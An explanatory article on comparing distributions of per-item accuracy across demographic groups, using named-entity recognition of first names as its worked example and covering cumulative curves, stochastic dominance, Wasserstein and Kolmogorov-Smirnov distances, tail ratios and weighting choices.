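# Comparing distributions of per-item accuracy across demographic groups

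## Group averages, per-item accuracy and cumulative curves

AI systems often work better for some groups of people than for others. Testers usually measure the difference by comparing each demographic group's average accuracy. A more detailed method computes an accuracy for each name, speaker or user, then compares how those accuracies are distributed within each group. The mathematics is simple enough to explain with a system that picks out first names in sentences.

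Named entity recognition (NER) is the task of marking the words in a text that name people, places or organisations. In "Fatima flew to Oslo", an NER system should mark Fatima as a person and Oslo as a place. Search systems and automatically compiled databases of facts often start with NER, so a name the system misses can be absent from every later stage.

Mishra, He and Belli (2020), in *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, asked whether named entity recognition systems find names common in some groups more often than names common in others. They used template sentences with blanks for names, so that only the names varied. One template produces both "Alya told Jasmine that Andrew could pay with cash" and "Alya told Theo that Ryan could pay with cash". If a system finds Jasmine and misses Theo, the wording around the names can't be the reason.

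### From trials to group averages

A trial tests one name in one sentence, and the system gets it right or wrong. Each name is an item with its own score, called per-item accuracy, which is the share of its trials that the system gets right. A name group is a list of names statistically associated with a demographic group. A person's demographic group can't be known for certain from their name, and Mishra and colleagues warn against using their lists to guess an individual's background.

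Take an invented test of ten names, five from each of two groups, with 20 sentences per name:

| Group A | Right, of 20 | Accuracy | Group B | Right, of 20 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 19 | 0.95 | B1 | 18 | 0.90 |
| A2 | 17 | 0.85 | B2 | 17 | 0.85 |
| A3 | 20 | 1.00 | B3 | 8 | 0.40 |
| A4 | 18 | 0.90 | B4 | 19 | 0.95 |
| A5 | 19 | 0.95 | B5 | 18 | 0.90 |
| Average | | 0.93 | Average | | 0.80 |

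A group's average is the mean of its per-item accuracies. Every name counts equally here, so group B's average is (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.40 + 0.95 + 0.90) / 5 = 0.80.

The system's accuracy over all ten names is 86.5%, which doesn't describe either group. Reporting the groups separately is already a large improvement. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) call this disaggregated evaluation and give a more extreme example of why it is needed. If a test set has 90 examples from one group and 10 from another, a system that gets all of the 90 right and all of the 10 wrong still has an overall accuracy of 90%.

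Less extreme versions appear in measured data. Alsayed (2026), in *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness*, reports a baseline system with an overall accuracy of 75.47%. Its false positive rate (the share of negative cases wrongly labeled positive) ranged from about 20% to 35% across racial groups and from about 25% to 46% across age groups. This example comes from the founder of an AI assurance firm and covers only one system, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

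*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) lists several standard ways to express differences between groups, including subgroup accuracy, precision and recall, min-max ratios, and worst-case subgroup performance. In the invented test, the min-max ratio is 0.80 / 0.93, or about 0.86, and the worst-case subgroup is B at 0.80. "Worst case" here means the group with the lowest average, not the worst-served members of a group. None of these figures shows that the system misses B3 in 12 of 20 sentences.

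One remedy is to divide the groups more finely. Barocas and colleagues note that "no group is a monolith" and cite the Gender Shades study of commercial systems that classify faces by gender. Those systems had higher error rates for women with darker skin than for women overall or for people with darker skin overall. But to use finer groups, an analyst must know in advance which labels to divide by and have those labels in the data. Per-item accuracy needs no further labels. B3 stands out at 0.40 whatever the cause, but its accuracy alone doesn't identify that cause.

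A gap between groups also needs interpretation before anyone calls it unfair. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, consider disaggregated evaluation crucial but show that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness. Even a model that predicts as well as possible for every group will generally score differently across them, because the groups' data differ. In medicine, for instance, social conditions affect both patients' characteristics and their outcomes. Templates remove one such difference by putting every name in the same sentences, but recordings of real speakers aren't guaranteed to match in this way. Comparing whole distributions doesn't solve this problem, because whatever confounds a comparison of averages can also confound a comparison of curves.

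### Building and reading the curve

The empirical cumulative distribution function (ECDF) displays all the per-item accuracies of a group at once. For each value x it gives the share of the group's items with accuracy at or below x:

F(x) = (number of items with accuracy ≤ x) / (number of items)

To draw it for group B, put the five accuracies in ascending order: 0.40, 0.85, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95. Accuracy goes on the horizontal axis and the share of names on the vertical axis. The curve starts on the left at height 0, because no name has an accuracy below 0.40. At 0.40 it passes B3 and jumps by one fifth, to 0.2. It then runs flat until 0.85, where it rises to 0.4. Two names share the accuracy 0.90, so the jump there is twice as high and takes the curve to 0.8. At 0.95 it reaches 1, and there it stays. The same procedure for group A gives the other row of this table:

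| Accuracy x | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: share of names at or below x | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Group B: share of names at or below x | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A histogram would be more familiar, but its shape depends on how wide the analyst makes the bars, and with a handful of names that choice can create or remove a bump. The ECDF doesn't require this choice. According to the documentation for *ecdfplot*, a function in the plotting library seaborn, the ECDF also makes it easier to compare several distributions directly, but harder to see basic features such as the centre and spread at a glance. It therefore helps to learn a routine for reading one.

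The height of a cumulative curve at a given accuracy is the share of names with that accuracy or lower. University of Virginia Library's *Understanding Empirical Cumulative Distribution Functions* demonstrates how to find this share by going straight up from the accuracy on the horizontal axis to the curve, then left to the vertical axis. At an accuracy of 0.60, the share is 0.2 (one name in five) for group B and 0 for group A.

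To find a percentile, the reader starts at a share on the vertical axis, moves across to the curve and then down to the accuracy. The 50th percentile, or median, is the accuracy at which the curve first reaches 0.5, which is 0.95 for group A and 0.90 for group B. The 20th percentile is 0.85 for A and only 0.40 for B. With five names, the 10th percentile is the same as the 20th because one name makes up the bottom fifth.

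The items with the lowest accuracy in a group, say the worst tenth, form its lower tail, at the bottom left of the curve. The curve is flat where there is a gap between items and steep where many items have similar accuracy, so a long flat stretch near the bottom means that a few items lie far below the rest. The textbook chapter *Visualizing distributions* has an example with exam scores. In its invented class of 50 students, about a quarter scored under 75 points and the median was 81. The curve is flat between 76 and 80 because no student scored between those values, and it climbs steeply at 80 because three students scored exactly 80.

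When the horizontal axis is accuracy, the better curve is the lower one, which also lies further to the right. This can be confusing because higher usually means better on a chart. At every accuracy in the table above, the share of names at or below that level is smaller for group A than for the other group, or equal. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (2018) defines one distribution as dominating another if its cumulative curve is nowhere above the other's. Some fields also require it to be strictly lower somewhere. The concept is useful, the paper explains, because it covers the whole range, including rare events in the tails, which a comparison of expected values does not. If the axis shows an error rate instead of an accuracy, the higher curve is better.

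Dominance is a demanding condition. Changing two scores in the invented test, A3 to 0.95 and B4 to 1.00, gives group B both the best name and the worst, and the curves cross. Group A does better below the crossing and group B does better above it, so which group the system serves better depends on the level of accuracy specified.

Instead of the ECDF, many papers plot the share of items with accuracy above x. This curve starts at 1 and falls, and a higher curve means better accuracy. According to the documentation of the plotting software Matplotlib, engineers call this an "exceedance" curve and the ordinary ECDF a "non-exceedance" curve.

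*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends this form for programs that learn to play video games, where scores differ widely from game to game. It also reports that with many games the curves often cross several times and dominance is rare. For scores that are never negative, the area under the mirrored curve equals the mean. For group B that area is 0.40 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.80, which is the group average. Different curves can have the same area, so nobody could reconstruct the curve from the average alone.

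Conventions vary between papers, so it is worth checking the axis labels. According to R Documentation's *ecdfPlot*, some authors swap the axes and put the accuracies on the vertical one. Mishra and colleagues describe their curves as giving the percentage of names with an accuracy lower than x, but the standard definition is "at or below x". The two definitions give different results only when some items have an accuracy of exactly x, but with few items the difference can be large. At 0.90, group B's share is 0.4 under the strict definition and 0.8 under the standard one. Their captions also call "more left skewed" accuracy better, which can sound backwards. The phrase means that most names have accuracies near 1 and a thin tail extends to the left, so the curve stays low until the far right.

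### Items, weights and reference values

Every comparison of this kind rests on three choices, and each can change the result without any change in the system under test.

One choice is what counts as an item. In the example, each name is an item. A tester could instead calculate an accuracy for each template, averaged over names, and the curve would show which templates are hard. For a speech recogniser, the natural item is the speaker, with that person's recordings as the trials. If each trial were an item, its accuracy would be 0 or 1, and the curve would have two steps and hold no more information than the average.

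The video-game paper involves a similar choice between plotting every training run on every game as a separate point and averaging the runs to plot one point per game. It recommends separate runs because the resulting curve has finer steps, is less sensitive to outliers and typically varies less by chance. That advice suits scores that can take many values. Right-or-wrong trials have to be averaged before their distribution is informative, and the choice of item determines which trials are averaged together.

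The group average also depends on how the names are weighted. Mishra and colleagues multiply each name's accuracy by p(n), its weight within the group, and sum the results. Equal weights give the average accuracy over a list of names, while weighting each name by how many people bear it comes closer to the average accuracy over people. If half the people in group B were called B3 and the other four names shared the rest equally, the group's average would drop from 0.80 to 0.65. If only 2% were called B3, it would rise to 0.89. The first jump in the ECDF, at 0.40, would be 0.5 high in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

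A tester can also introduce weights without noticing. Suppose the tester runs 200 sentences for B3 instead of 20, the system gets 80 of them right, and the tester pools all of group B's trials. The pooled accuracy is 152 out of 280, or 0.54, although no name's accuracy has changed. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), a study of prompts that ask language models to answer as members of particular groups, guards against this by first averaging within each combination of model, configuration, task and group. It then weights those averages equally, so that groups with more observations don't dominate the result.

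The public website LMArena ranks language models without such a rule, using visitors' votes between two models' answers. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 of these votes. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software, and one puzzle about counting the letters in "strawberry" came up 205 times with minor variations. The models' order changed from one type of prompt to another, so the overall ranking partly reflects what visitors happened to type.

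Two groups can have identical curves and both be served poorly, so the plot also needs a reference value, which is a fixed accuracy drawn as a vertical line. The height at which a group's curve meets the line is the share of that group's items with accuracy at or below that value. The video-game paper rescales its scores so that 0 is the performance of a program acting at random and 1 is that of an average human. Mishra and colleagues use the model's accuracy for a made-up name it has never seen, which indicates how well it can do from the surrounding sentence alone.

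The size of the gap between the groups depends on the reference value. At 0.80, no names in group A and one in group B fall below it. At 0.92, the counts are two and four, and at 0.97 they are four and five. A tester who sets the reference value after seeing the curves can choose whichever gap suits the argument, so the value needs a reason that doesn't depend on the results.

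## What an average hides, shown by arithmetic

A group's average accuracy is also an area on the ECDF plot. Take a group of n names. A name with accuracy a raises the curve by 1/n, and the curve keeps that extra height from a to the right-hand edge at 1. The name therefore adds a rectangle of height 1/n and width 1 − a, and that width is the name's error rate. All n rectangles together make up the area under the curve, so the area is the group's average error rate:

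average accuracy = 1 − (area under the ECDF from 0 to 1)

In the five-name test, B3's rectangle has an area of 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.12. The other four names in group B add 0.03, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01, for a total of 0.20. Subtracting this from 1 gives the group average of 0.80. The lecture note *Tail Integration* proves the matching formula for exceedance curves. According to *Demystifying the Integrated Tail Probability Expectation Formula* (Lo, 2019), textbooks often leave this formula to an end-of-chapter exercise, and most courses overlook its geometric meaning.

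The geometry becomes useful with two groups, because subtracting one average from the other gives the area between the curves, with a sign:

average of A − average of B = (area where B's curve is higher) − (area where A's curve is higher)

In the five-name test, B's curve is never below A's, so the second area is zero and the first equals the whole gap of 0.13. If the curves cross, both areas are positive and partly or completely cancel.

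### Two groups that both average 0.90

A second invented test has 20 names per group and 50 sentences per name. In group A, the system gets 45 sentences right for every name, an accuracy of 0.90. In group B, it gets 49 right for 18 names (0.98) and 9 right for the other two (0.18). Group B's average is (18 × 0.98 + 2 × 0.18) / 20 = 0.90.

A tester who compares averages finds no difference. Yet a tenth of B's names have an accuracy below 0.5, and none of A's do.

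On the plot, B's curve rises to 0.1 at an accuracy of 0.18 and stays flat until 0.98. A's curve stays at 0 until 0.90 and then jumps to 1. Between 0.18 and 0.90, B's curve is higher by 0.1, for an area of 0.72 × 0.1 = 0.072. Between 0.90 and 0.98, A's curve is higher by 0.9, for an area of 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.072. The difference between the two groups' average accuracies is one area minus the other, which is zero.

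Adding the two areas gives 0.144, the Wasserstein distance between the groups. When the groups are the same size, a simpler method is to sort both lists by accuracy, pair the names that have the same rank, and average the absolute differences. Here two pairs differ by 0.72 and 18 pairs by 0.08, so the two failing names account for half of the distance. *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* (2015) calls these differences "horizontal" because the method compares the accuracies that two groups reach at the same percentile. The distance is also known as the earth mover's distance. *Enforcing Demographic Coherence* (2025), which recommends it for comparing a model's confidence across groups, explains that if each distribution is a mound of dirt, the distance is the effort needed to reshape one mound into the other, which increases with how far the dirt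 has to move.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between the curves. In this test it is 0.9, close to its maximum of 1, but the gap lies between accuracies of 0.90 and 0.98, where most of B's names do slightly better than A's. For most uses that difference is harmless. The two failing names produce a gap of only 0.1, and if their accuracy rose from 0.18 to 0.88, the distance would still be 0.9.

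Pagès and Panloup (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and discrepancies versus Wasserstein distances*, give a starker example. One distribution has all its values at 0.5, and the other has half its values at 0.5 and half slightly higher. As that difference shrinks, the Wasserstein distance approaches zero but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance stays at 0.5. With accuracies, the Wasserstein distance can't stay large while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance approaches zero. Accuracies lie between 0 and 1, so the area between the two cumulative curves (the Wasserstein distance) is never larger than their biggest vertical gap (the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance).

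Differences between groups can also cancel out in the averages of measured data. Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan (2026), in *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, tested five systems that estimate gaze direction from a picture. Each frame is an item, and they measured its error in degrees. One system, GazeTR, had an average error of 20.553 degrees on faces labelled Caucasian and 20.576 degrees on faces labelled Afro-American. The averages differ by only 0.023 degrees, but the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 3.027 degrees, which is possible only if the curves cross.

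The researchers got that result after retraining GazeTR with more weight on the smaller groups. Before the retraining, the averages were 0.444 degrees apart and the Wasserstein distance was 2.581 degrees. Retraining almost closed the gap between the averages but moved the two distributions further apart.

### When the average is a safe guide

If one group has first-order dominance over the other, meaning that its ECDF is nowhere above the other's, no differences cancel in the averages, so the gap between them equals the Wasserstein distance. The same group also does at least as well as the other at every percentile and every threshold. This gives a quick check on published figures. CrossGaze, another system in the gaze study, had average errors of 16.790 and 21.157 degrees for the two groups. The gap is 4.367 degrees and the Wasserstein distance is 4.368, so the two curves hardly cross.

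Even then, the average reliably shows only the direction of the difference. The average gap of 0.13 in the five-name test combines a gap of 0.45 between the two worst names with gaps of 0.05 between the other pairs.

Second-order dominance is a weaker condition that allows some crossings. One group dominates another in the second order if, for every accuracy x, the area under its ECDF from 0 to x is no larger than the area under the other group's. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) gives an equivalent definition that is easier to interpret. The dominant group's mean accuracy must be at least as high as the other's when comparing the worst 1% of each group, the worst 2%, the worst 10% and so on up to the whole group. Since the whole group is included, the dominant group can't have the lower average.

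In the 20-name test, group A dominates group B in this sense. The worst tenth of the names averages 0.90 in A and 0.18 in B, the worst half averages 0.90 and 0.82, and the averages over all 20 names are equal. Anyone who prefers higher accuracy will choose a distribution with first-order dominance. Second-order dominance is enough for people who also think that raising a name from 0.2 to 0.3 is worth at least as much as raising one from 0.8 to 0.9.

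So if second-order dominance holds, the group with the worse lower tail can't have the higher average, although the averages may tie. But you can't tell from the averages whether dominance holds. Suppose the 18 good names in group B improve from 0.98 to 0.99. B's average rises to 0.909, above A's, while its worst tenth remains at 0.18. Neither group now dominates in either order, and choosing between them means weighing severe failures on two names against a small gain on 18.

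### Dominance in the benchmarking of language models

Nitsure and colleagues used these ideas to compare how well 12 language models follow instructions. They combined eight automatic metrics into one score for each response on a 5,000-example test set, then compared the models' score distributions. The items here are responses and the groups are models, but the arithmetic is the same.

The models' percentile curves gave no clear order, so first-order dominance was of limited use. The means of the worst shares of responses, known in finance as tail values at risk, separated the models better. They also suit the purpose of the test because the comparison starts with the worst responses. A few terrible responses immediately put a model behind, and good responses count only as the share widens to include them.

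A common alternative is to subtract the standard deviation from the mean, as a penalty for unevenness. Nitsure and colleagues point out that this measure can contradict second-order dominance. Suppose one group has ten names at 0.90, and another has nine at 0.90 and one at 1.00. The second group is at least as good at every rank. But its mean is 0.91 and its standard deviation is 0.03, so it scores 0.88 against the first group's 0.90, because the one higher accuracy raises the standard deviation more than the mean.

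Flan-T5 ranked sixth by mean win rate, a leaderboard measure of how often a model beats its rivals, but close to last under every other ordering in the study. The researchers reasonably treat this as a warning about mean win rate. It is weaker evidence against average accuracy, because an average keeps the size of each win and loss, which a win rate discards. In a separate comparison of five models on toxic output, first-order and second-order rankings agreed, with a few exceptions.

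Real curves often miss dominance by a small amount, so benchmark designers also use "almost" dominance. They compare two distributions percentile by percentile, square the differences, and calculate the violation ratio, which is the share of the squared total that goes against the claimed order. In the 20-name test, the claim that A dominates B in the first order fails for 90% of the names, but only by 0.08 each, so the violation ratio is 0.10. Nitsure and colleagues tried limits of 0.08, 0.25 and 0.4. The claim would fail the first and pass the other two, so the result depends on which limit the tester chooses.

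An item may also have several scores, such as a name's accuracy in each of two languages. Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024) extend almost dominance to this case in *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*. They argue that combining the scores first ignores how the scores depend on each other.

It isn't clear how often the tail changes a conclusion in practice. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, had three language models judge the answers of 11 models to 901 socially sensitive prompts, and computed each model's mean harm score and the mean of its worst 5% of scores. They argue that means hide the worst behaviour. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a slightly higher mean than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.463 against 0.449) but a lower mean in the tail (3.50 against 3.78). The other nine models have the same rank by both measures. Someone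 who wanted only to rank these models would have lost very little by using the mean.

### What each summary leaves out

Researchers can rarely discuss every point on a curve in a paper, so they summarise the curve with one or two numbers. The table compares group A, which has an accuracy of 0.90 on each of its 20 names, with three other groups of 20 names.

| | B: 18 names at 0.98, 2 at 0.18 | C: all at 0.76 | D: all at 0.92 |
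|---|---|---|---|
| Average, compared with A's | 0 | −0.14 | +0.02 |
| Share of names below 0.5 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 10th percentile | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Mean of the worst tenth | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Wasserstein distance from A | 0.144 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance from A | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The share below a threshold is the easiest of these to explain to a non-specialist, and it is useful when a system becomes worthless below some level of accuracy. It ignores how far below the threshold a name falls, so 0.18 and 0.49 count the same at a threshold of 0.5. The choice of threshold can also change which group looks worse. Group B looks worse at 0.5, but group A looks worse at 0.95, because every name in A falls below that threshold and only two in B do.

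A low percentile doesn't need a threshold, but it depends on a single point of the curve. Group B's 10th percentile is 0.18 and its 11th is 0.98, so a tester who chose the 15th would report that B's worst-served names do better than A's.

The mean of the worst tenth reflects how severe the failures are. If B's two worst names improved from 0.18 to 0.40, this mean would rise, but the share below 0.5 wouldn't change. However, the worst-tenth mean rests on very few items, in this case two names, and leaves out the other 90% of the group, so it can supplement the average but not replace it.

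An older fairness measure compares how often a model gives each group a favourable prediction, so it depends on the threshold for calling a prediction favourable. *Fairness Through Matching* (2025) avoids this by using the Wasserstein and Kolmogorov-Smirnov distances between the two groups' predictions. A distance of zero means that both groups receive similar predictions, even if those predictions are wrong more often for one group. Applied to per-item accuracy, the same formulas measure how differently the system performs for the two groups.

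Neither distance shows which group does better or where on the curve the difference lies. Groups B and C are almost equally far from A by the Wasserstein distance, although C's names are all moderately worse and B has two names the system can barely find. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance from A is larger for the harmless group D than for B. Akgül and colleagues note that neither measure has an accepted threshold for fairness, and a significance test is needed to judge whether an observed distance could be due to chance.

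For a study concerned with names that have low accuracy, the two most useful numbers are the mean accuracy over all names and the mean over the worst tenth. The study should show the full curve alongside them.

### Large tail ratios from a small shift

Concentrating on the tail can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose the accuracies in two large groups follow normal curves with the same standard deviation, 0.1, and means of 0.80 and 0.75. Every percentile in the second group is exactly 0.05 lower, so the difference in averages describes the whole difference between the groups. The shares below various thresholds still look very different:

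| Threshold | Share below, mean 0.80 | Share below, mean 0.75 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50% | 69% | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | 16% | 31% | 1.9 |
| 0.6 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 4.6 |

A headline could truthfully state that names in the second group are more than four times as likely to fall below 0.5. It would sound like a discovery about the tail, but anyone who knew the two means and the standard deviation could have calculated it. (Normal curves fit accuracies only roughly, since they put a few names above 1.)

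Voracek, Mohr and Hagmann (2013) point out in *On the Importance of Tail Ratios for Psychological Science* that small differences in means can produce marked imbalances in the tails. Differences in spread can do so even when the means are equal.

The ratio also tends to grow as a system improves. If both groups in the table gained 0.1, the shares below 0.6 would fall from 2.3% and 6.7% to 0.13% and 0.62%. The difference in means would still be 0.05, but the ratio would rise from 2.9 to 4.6. Lambert and Subramanian (2012) study the same pattern in poverty and mortality, where relative gaps between demographic groups can widen while conditions improve for everyone. They prove that this happens when the groups' distributions meet a stochastic ordering condition.

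A simple check is to add the difference in averages to every score in the lower group and redraw the curves. The tail gap between the two normal curves then disappears. In the 20-name test, the averages are already equal, so the whole tail gap remains. In the five-name test, adding 0.13 raises B3 only to 0.53, far below the 0.85 of A's worst name. Large tail ratios, including those in speech recognition, need this check before anyone treats them as evidence of a separate problem in the tail.

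A ratio can describe real harm even if it adds no information about the shape of the curves. If a system is unusable when accuracy is below 0.5, the names below that threshold matter whether or not a shift in the curve caused their low accuracy.

### Counting names or counting bearers

The 20-name test gives each name equal weight. If each name is instead weighted by the share of people in the group who have it, the area identity still holds, with each rectangle's height equal to its name's weight. But the new weights can reverse the result. If 1% of the people in group B have one of the two failing names, the group's average rises from 0.90 to 0.972. If 30% do, it falls to 0.74.

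The argument for weighting each name by the number of people who have it is that people experience the errors. A system that fails on a very common name affects more people than one that fails on a rare name, so a company estimating how many of its customers will have trouble needs the weighted figure.

Equal weights suit a different question, whether the system can handle the range of names in a group, and they keep rare names from being overlooked. If only 1% of people in group B have the two failing names, the worst tenth of the group, weighted by people, has a mean accuracy of 0.90. This is the same as in group A, because nine-tenths of that worst tenth have names with an accuracy of 0.98. The summary no longer reveals the failure, although it is just as severe for the people with those two names.

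*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on language models, reports that performance falls as information becomes rarer in the training data. If the same holds for names, weighting each name by the number of people who have it will usually raise the average and shrink the lower tail. The effect will be smaller in a group where many people have rare names, because those names together carry a large share of the weight.

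Counts of how many people have each name come from a particular country and period. They may not match how often the names appear in a news archive, where one famous person can account for most mentions of a name. Reporting both versions takes little work, and a large difference between them shows that the result depends on how common the failing names are.

### Equal curves can be equally bad

None of these measures detects low accuracy that both groups share. If every name in both groups had an accuracy of 0.40, the averages would match and both distances would be zero.

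Attempts to reduce bias can bring groups' average errors closer together while their error distributions move further apart. Akgül and colleagues retrained the gaze system MCGaze so that errors on smaller groups counted for more. On one dataset, its average error rose from 11.259 to 18.314 degrees for faces labelled Asian and from 10.253 to 18.481 degrees for faces labelled Caucasian. The gap between the averages shrank from about 1 degree to 0.17, and a t-test no longer found a significant difference, but the Wasserstein distance between the two error distributions rose from 1.016 to 1.503 degrees.

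## The 2020 test of name recognition across eight groups of names

Mishra and colleagues, then at Twitter, tested six English NER systems that developers could download or train. The systems found names from some demographic groups more reliably than names from others, both in templates and in real news sentences. Word vectors designed to reduce bias didn't solve the problem. ELMo, a language model that represents each word using its characters and the surrounding sentence, gave the most even results across groups. Newer models have since replaced these systems, but the study is still a good worked example of the method.

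### The name lists

The test covered women and men under each of the labels White, Black, Hispanic and Muslim. Seven of the eight groups had 15 names and one had 16. (That makes 121, although the paper gives the total as 123.)

| Group | Some of the names |
|---|---|
| White women | Amanda, Colleen, Emily, Heather |
| White men | Adam, Greg, Matthew, Roger |
| Black women | Ebony, Lakisha, Shaniqua, Yvette |
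| Black men | Darnell, Jamel, Leroy, Theo |
| Hispanic women | Camila, María, Victoria, Ximena |
| Hispanic men | Daniel, José, Mateo, Santiago |
| Muslim women | Fatima, Jana, Salma, Zoya |
| Muslim men | Ahmed, Mohammed, Omar, Syed |

ConceptNet, an open database of everyday knowledge, has a file called *bias.py* that its developers use to check word vectors for prejudice. The file includes every name in the test except Nichelle, the sixteenth name for Black women. The list for Black women also includes the almost identical Nishelle.

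The White and Black names came from an earlier test of word vectors, which had taken them from a psychology experiment published in 1998. The earlier test left out Black names that were too rare in its text collection and dropped the same number of White names at random to keep the lists equal. For the Hispanic and Muslim lists, ConceptNet's developers preferred names that their own word vectors covered. The Muslim names came from baby-name websites, according to ConceptNet's *You weren’t supposed to actually implement it, Google*, and the developer who compiled them acknowledges that the list "conflates religion and ethnicity".

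The Black, Hispanic and Muslim lists lean towards names that are fairly common in text. Names too rare to have a word vector, which the systems were most likely to miss, had little chance of being included. The study therefore probably understates how badly these systems handled rare names from those groups. Some names also fit more than one group. Daniel, Samuel and Victoria are on the Hispanic lists but are also common among English speakers, which probably raises the Hispanic averages.

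### Templates and news sentences

The templates came from Winogender, a set of 120 handwritten sentence patterns that *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018) introduced. Each pattern mentions a person by occupation, a second person, and a pronoun that refers to one of them, as in "The technician told the customer that he could pay with cash". Switching between "he" and "she" shows whether a system links certain occupations more readily to one gender. To test name recognition, Mishra and colleagues replaced both people and the pronoun with names.

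With 123 names, there are 123 × 122 × 121 ways to fill the three places with different names, or about 1.8 million. Multiplying by the 120 patterns gives the study's total of about 217 million sentences. Each name appears in about 5.3 million of them. Because every combination occurs, all names appear in the same wordings and positions, and with practically the same other names.

Across those 5.3 million trials, a name can appear in only 360 different places (120 patterns with three positions each), and the only other variation comes from the other two names. In the third position, the name replaces a pronoun and is usually the subject of a clause. *WinoPron* (2024), a later revision of Winogender, counts 89 patterns with a subject pronoun such as "he", 27 with a possessive such as "his" and only four with an object pronoun such as "him". Extra sentences also can't make up for having only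 about 15 names in each group.

The second set consists of 289 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of news text with names marked by hand. The researchers replaced the person's name in each sentence with each name on their lists in turn, which produced about 35,000 sentences. This test has far fewer trials per name, but journalists wrote its sentences, so they vary more naturally than the templates. The differences between groups appeared in both sets, which suggests that the templates' artificial wording isn't their only cause.

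### The six systems

Three of the systems shared a design and the CoNLL-2003 training data but used different word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so the vector for "Oslo" is close to the vector for "Stockholm".

- GloVe gives every word one fixed vector, learned from a large collection of text. "Santiago" has the same vector in a sentence about Chile as in one about a man called Santiago.
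- Numberbatch also gives each word a fixed vector but adds information from ConceptNet. According to Speer, Chin and colleagues, in *ConceptNet Numberbatch*, the build process counteracts stereotypes and makes the vectors less prejudiced than GloVe's.
- ELMo computes a new vector each time a word appears, from its characters and the rest of the sentence. It can therefore produce a useful vector for a name that it has never seen.

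The other three were ready-made: Stanford University's CoreNLP, and a small and a large model from the software library spaCy. A difference in results between GloVe and ELMo comes largely from how they represent words, but one between CoreNLP and ELMo is harder to explain because their designs and training data also differ.

The study left out BERT, a type of language model that was already in wide use by 2020.

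### Three ways to measure the results

The first measure is the group's average accuracy, Σ p(n) × a(n), where a(n) is the accuracy for name n and p(n) is that name's weight. A sentence counts as correct only if the system labels the name as a person, so labelling Santiago as a place is an error, and so is giving it no label.

The second measure is each group's ECDF, which the researchers compared with the accuracy for the made-up name, called an out-of-vocabulary (OOV) name:

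share below the OOV name = (names in the group with a(n) < a(OOV)) / (all names in the group)

For the third measure, the researchers compared percentiles of the system's confidence across groups. Confidence is the system's estimate of the probability that a label is correct.

Confidence matters because many applications discard labels whose confidence falls below a cut-off. Suppose a system correctly labels both Emily and Zoya in 95% of sentences, but with a typical confidence of 0.99 for Emily and 0.70 for Zoya. A database that accepts only labels with confidence above 0.80 would include most mentions of Emily and omit most mentions of Zoya, although the system is equally accurate on both names.

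### Group averages

Across the six systems, names on the White lists were the most likely to be recognized. With GloVe, the average accuracy was 0.97 for both White groups and 0.79 for Hispanic men. The difference looks larger in error rates, because 21% is seven times 3%.

An error rate of 21% on the 15 Hispanic men's names could mean that GloVe always missed three of the names and almost always found the other 12, or that it found each of the 15 in 79% of sentences. A developer could look for something unusual about the three names in the first case, but in the second the problem affects all 15.

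The fact that Santiago is also a city can explain at most slightly more than a third of the 0.18 gap. With equal weights, even if GloVe missed Santiago every time, that one name would lower the average of a 15-name group by at most 1/15, or about 0.07. Spelling may also contribute, because ConceptNet's file has accents on six of the 15 names, including José and Matías, and English text often omits accents.

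Daniel and Samuel may also be raising the group's average. If GloVe recognised those two names as well as it recognised the White names, at 0.97, the other 13 would average only 0.76.

### Nearly equal means, different spreads

Mean accuracy does not show how much a model's accuracy varies from name to name, and CoreNLP and ELMo are the clearest example. In the template sentences, their mean accuracies over all names were almost the same, at 0.887 and 0.881, but the standard deviation across names was 0.220 for CoreNLP and 0.126 for ELMo.

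Accuracy can't exceed 1, so when the mean is 0.887, a standard deviation as large as 0.220 requires some very low scores. It is possible to calculate how low. Call the lowest accuracy L and the mean m. Every accuracy a lies between L and 1, so (1 − a)(a − L) is never negative, and neither is its average over all names. Rearranging that average gives

variance ≤ (1 − m)(m − L)

CoreNLP's standard deviation is 0.22, so its variance is 0.0484. Dividing the variance by 1 − m, which is 0.113, shows that the lowest accuracy is at least 0.428 below the mean.

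| System | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Lowest accuracy can't be higher than |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreNLP | 0.887 | 0.220 | 0.46 |
| ELMo | 0.881 | 0.126 | 0.75 |

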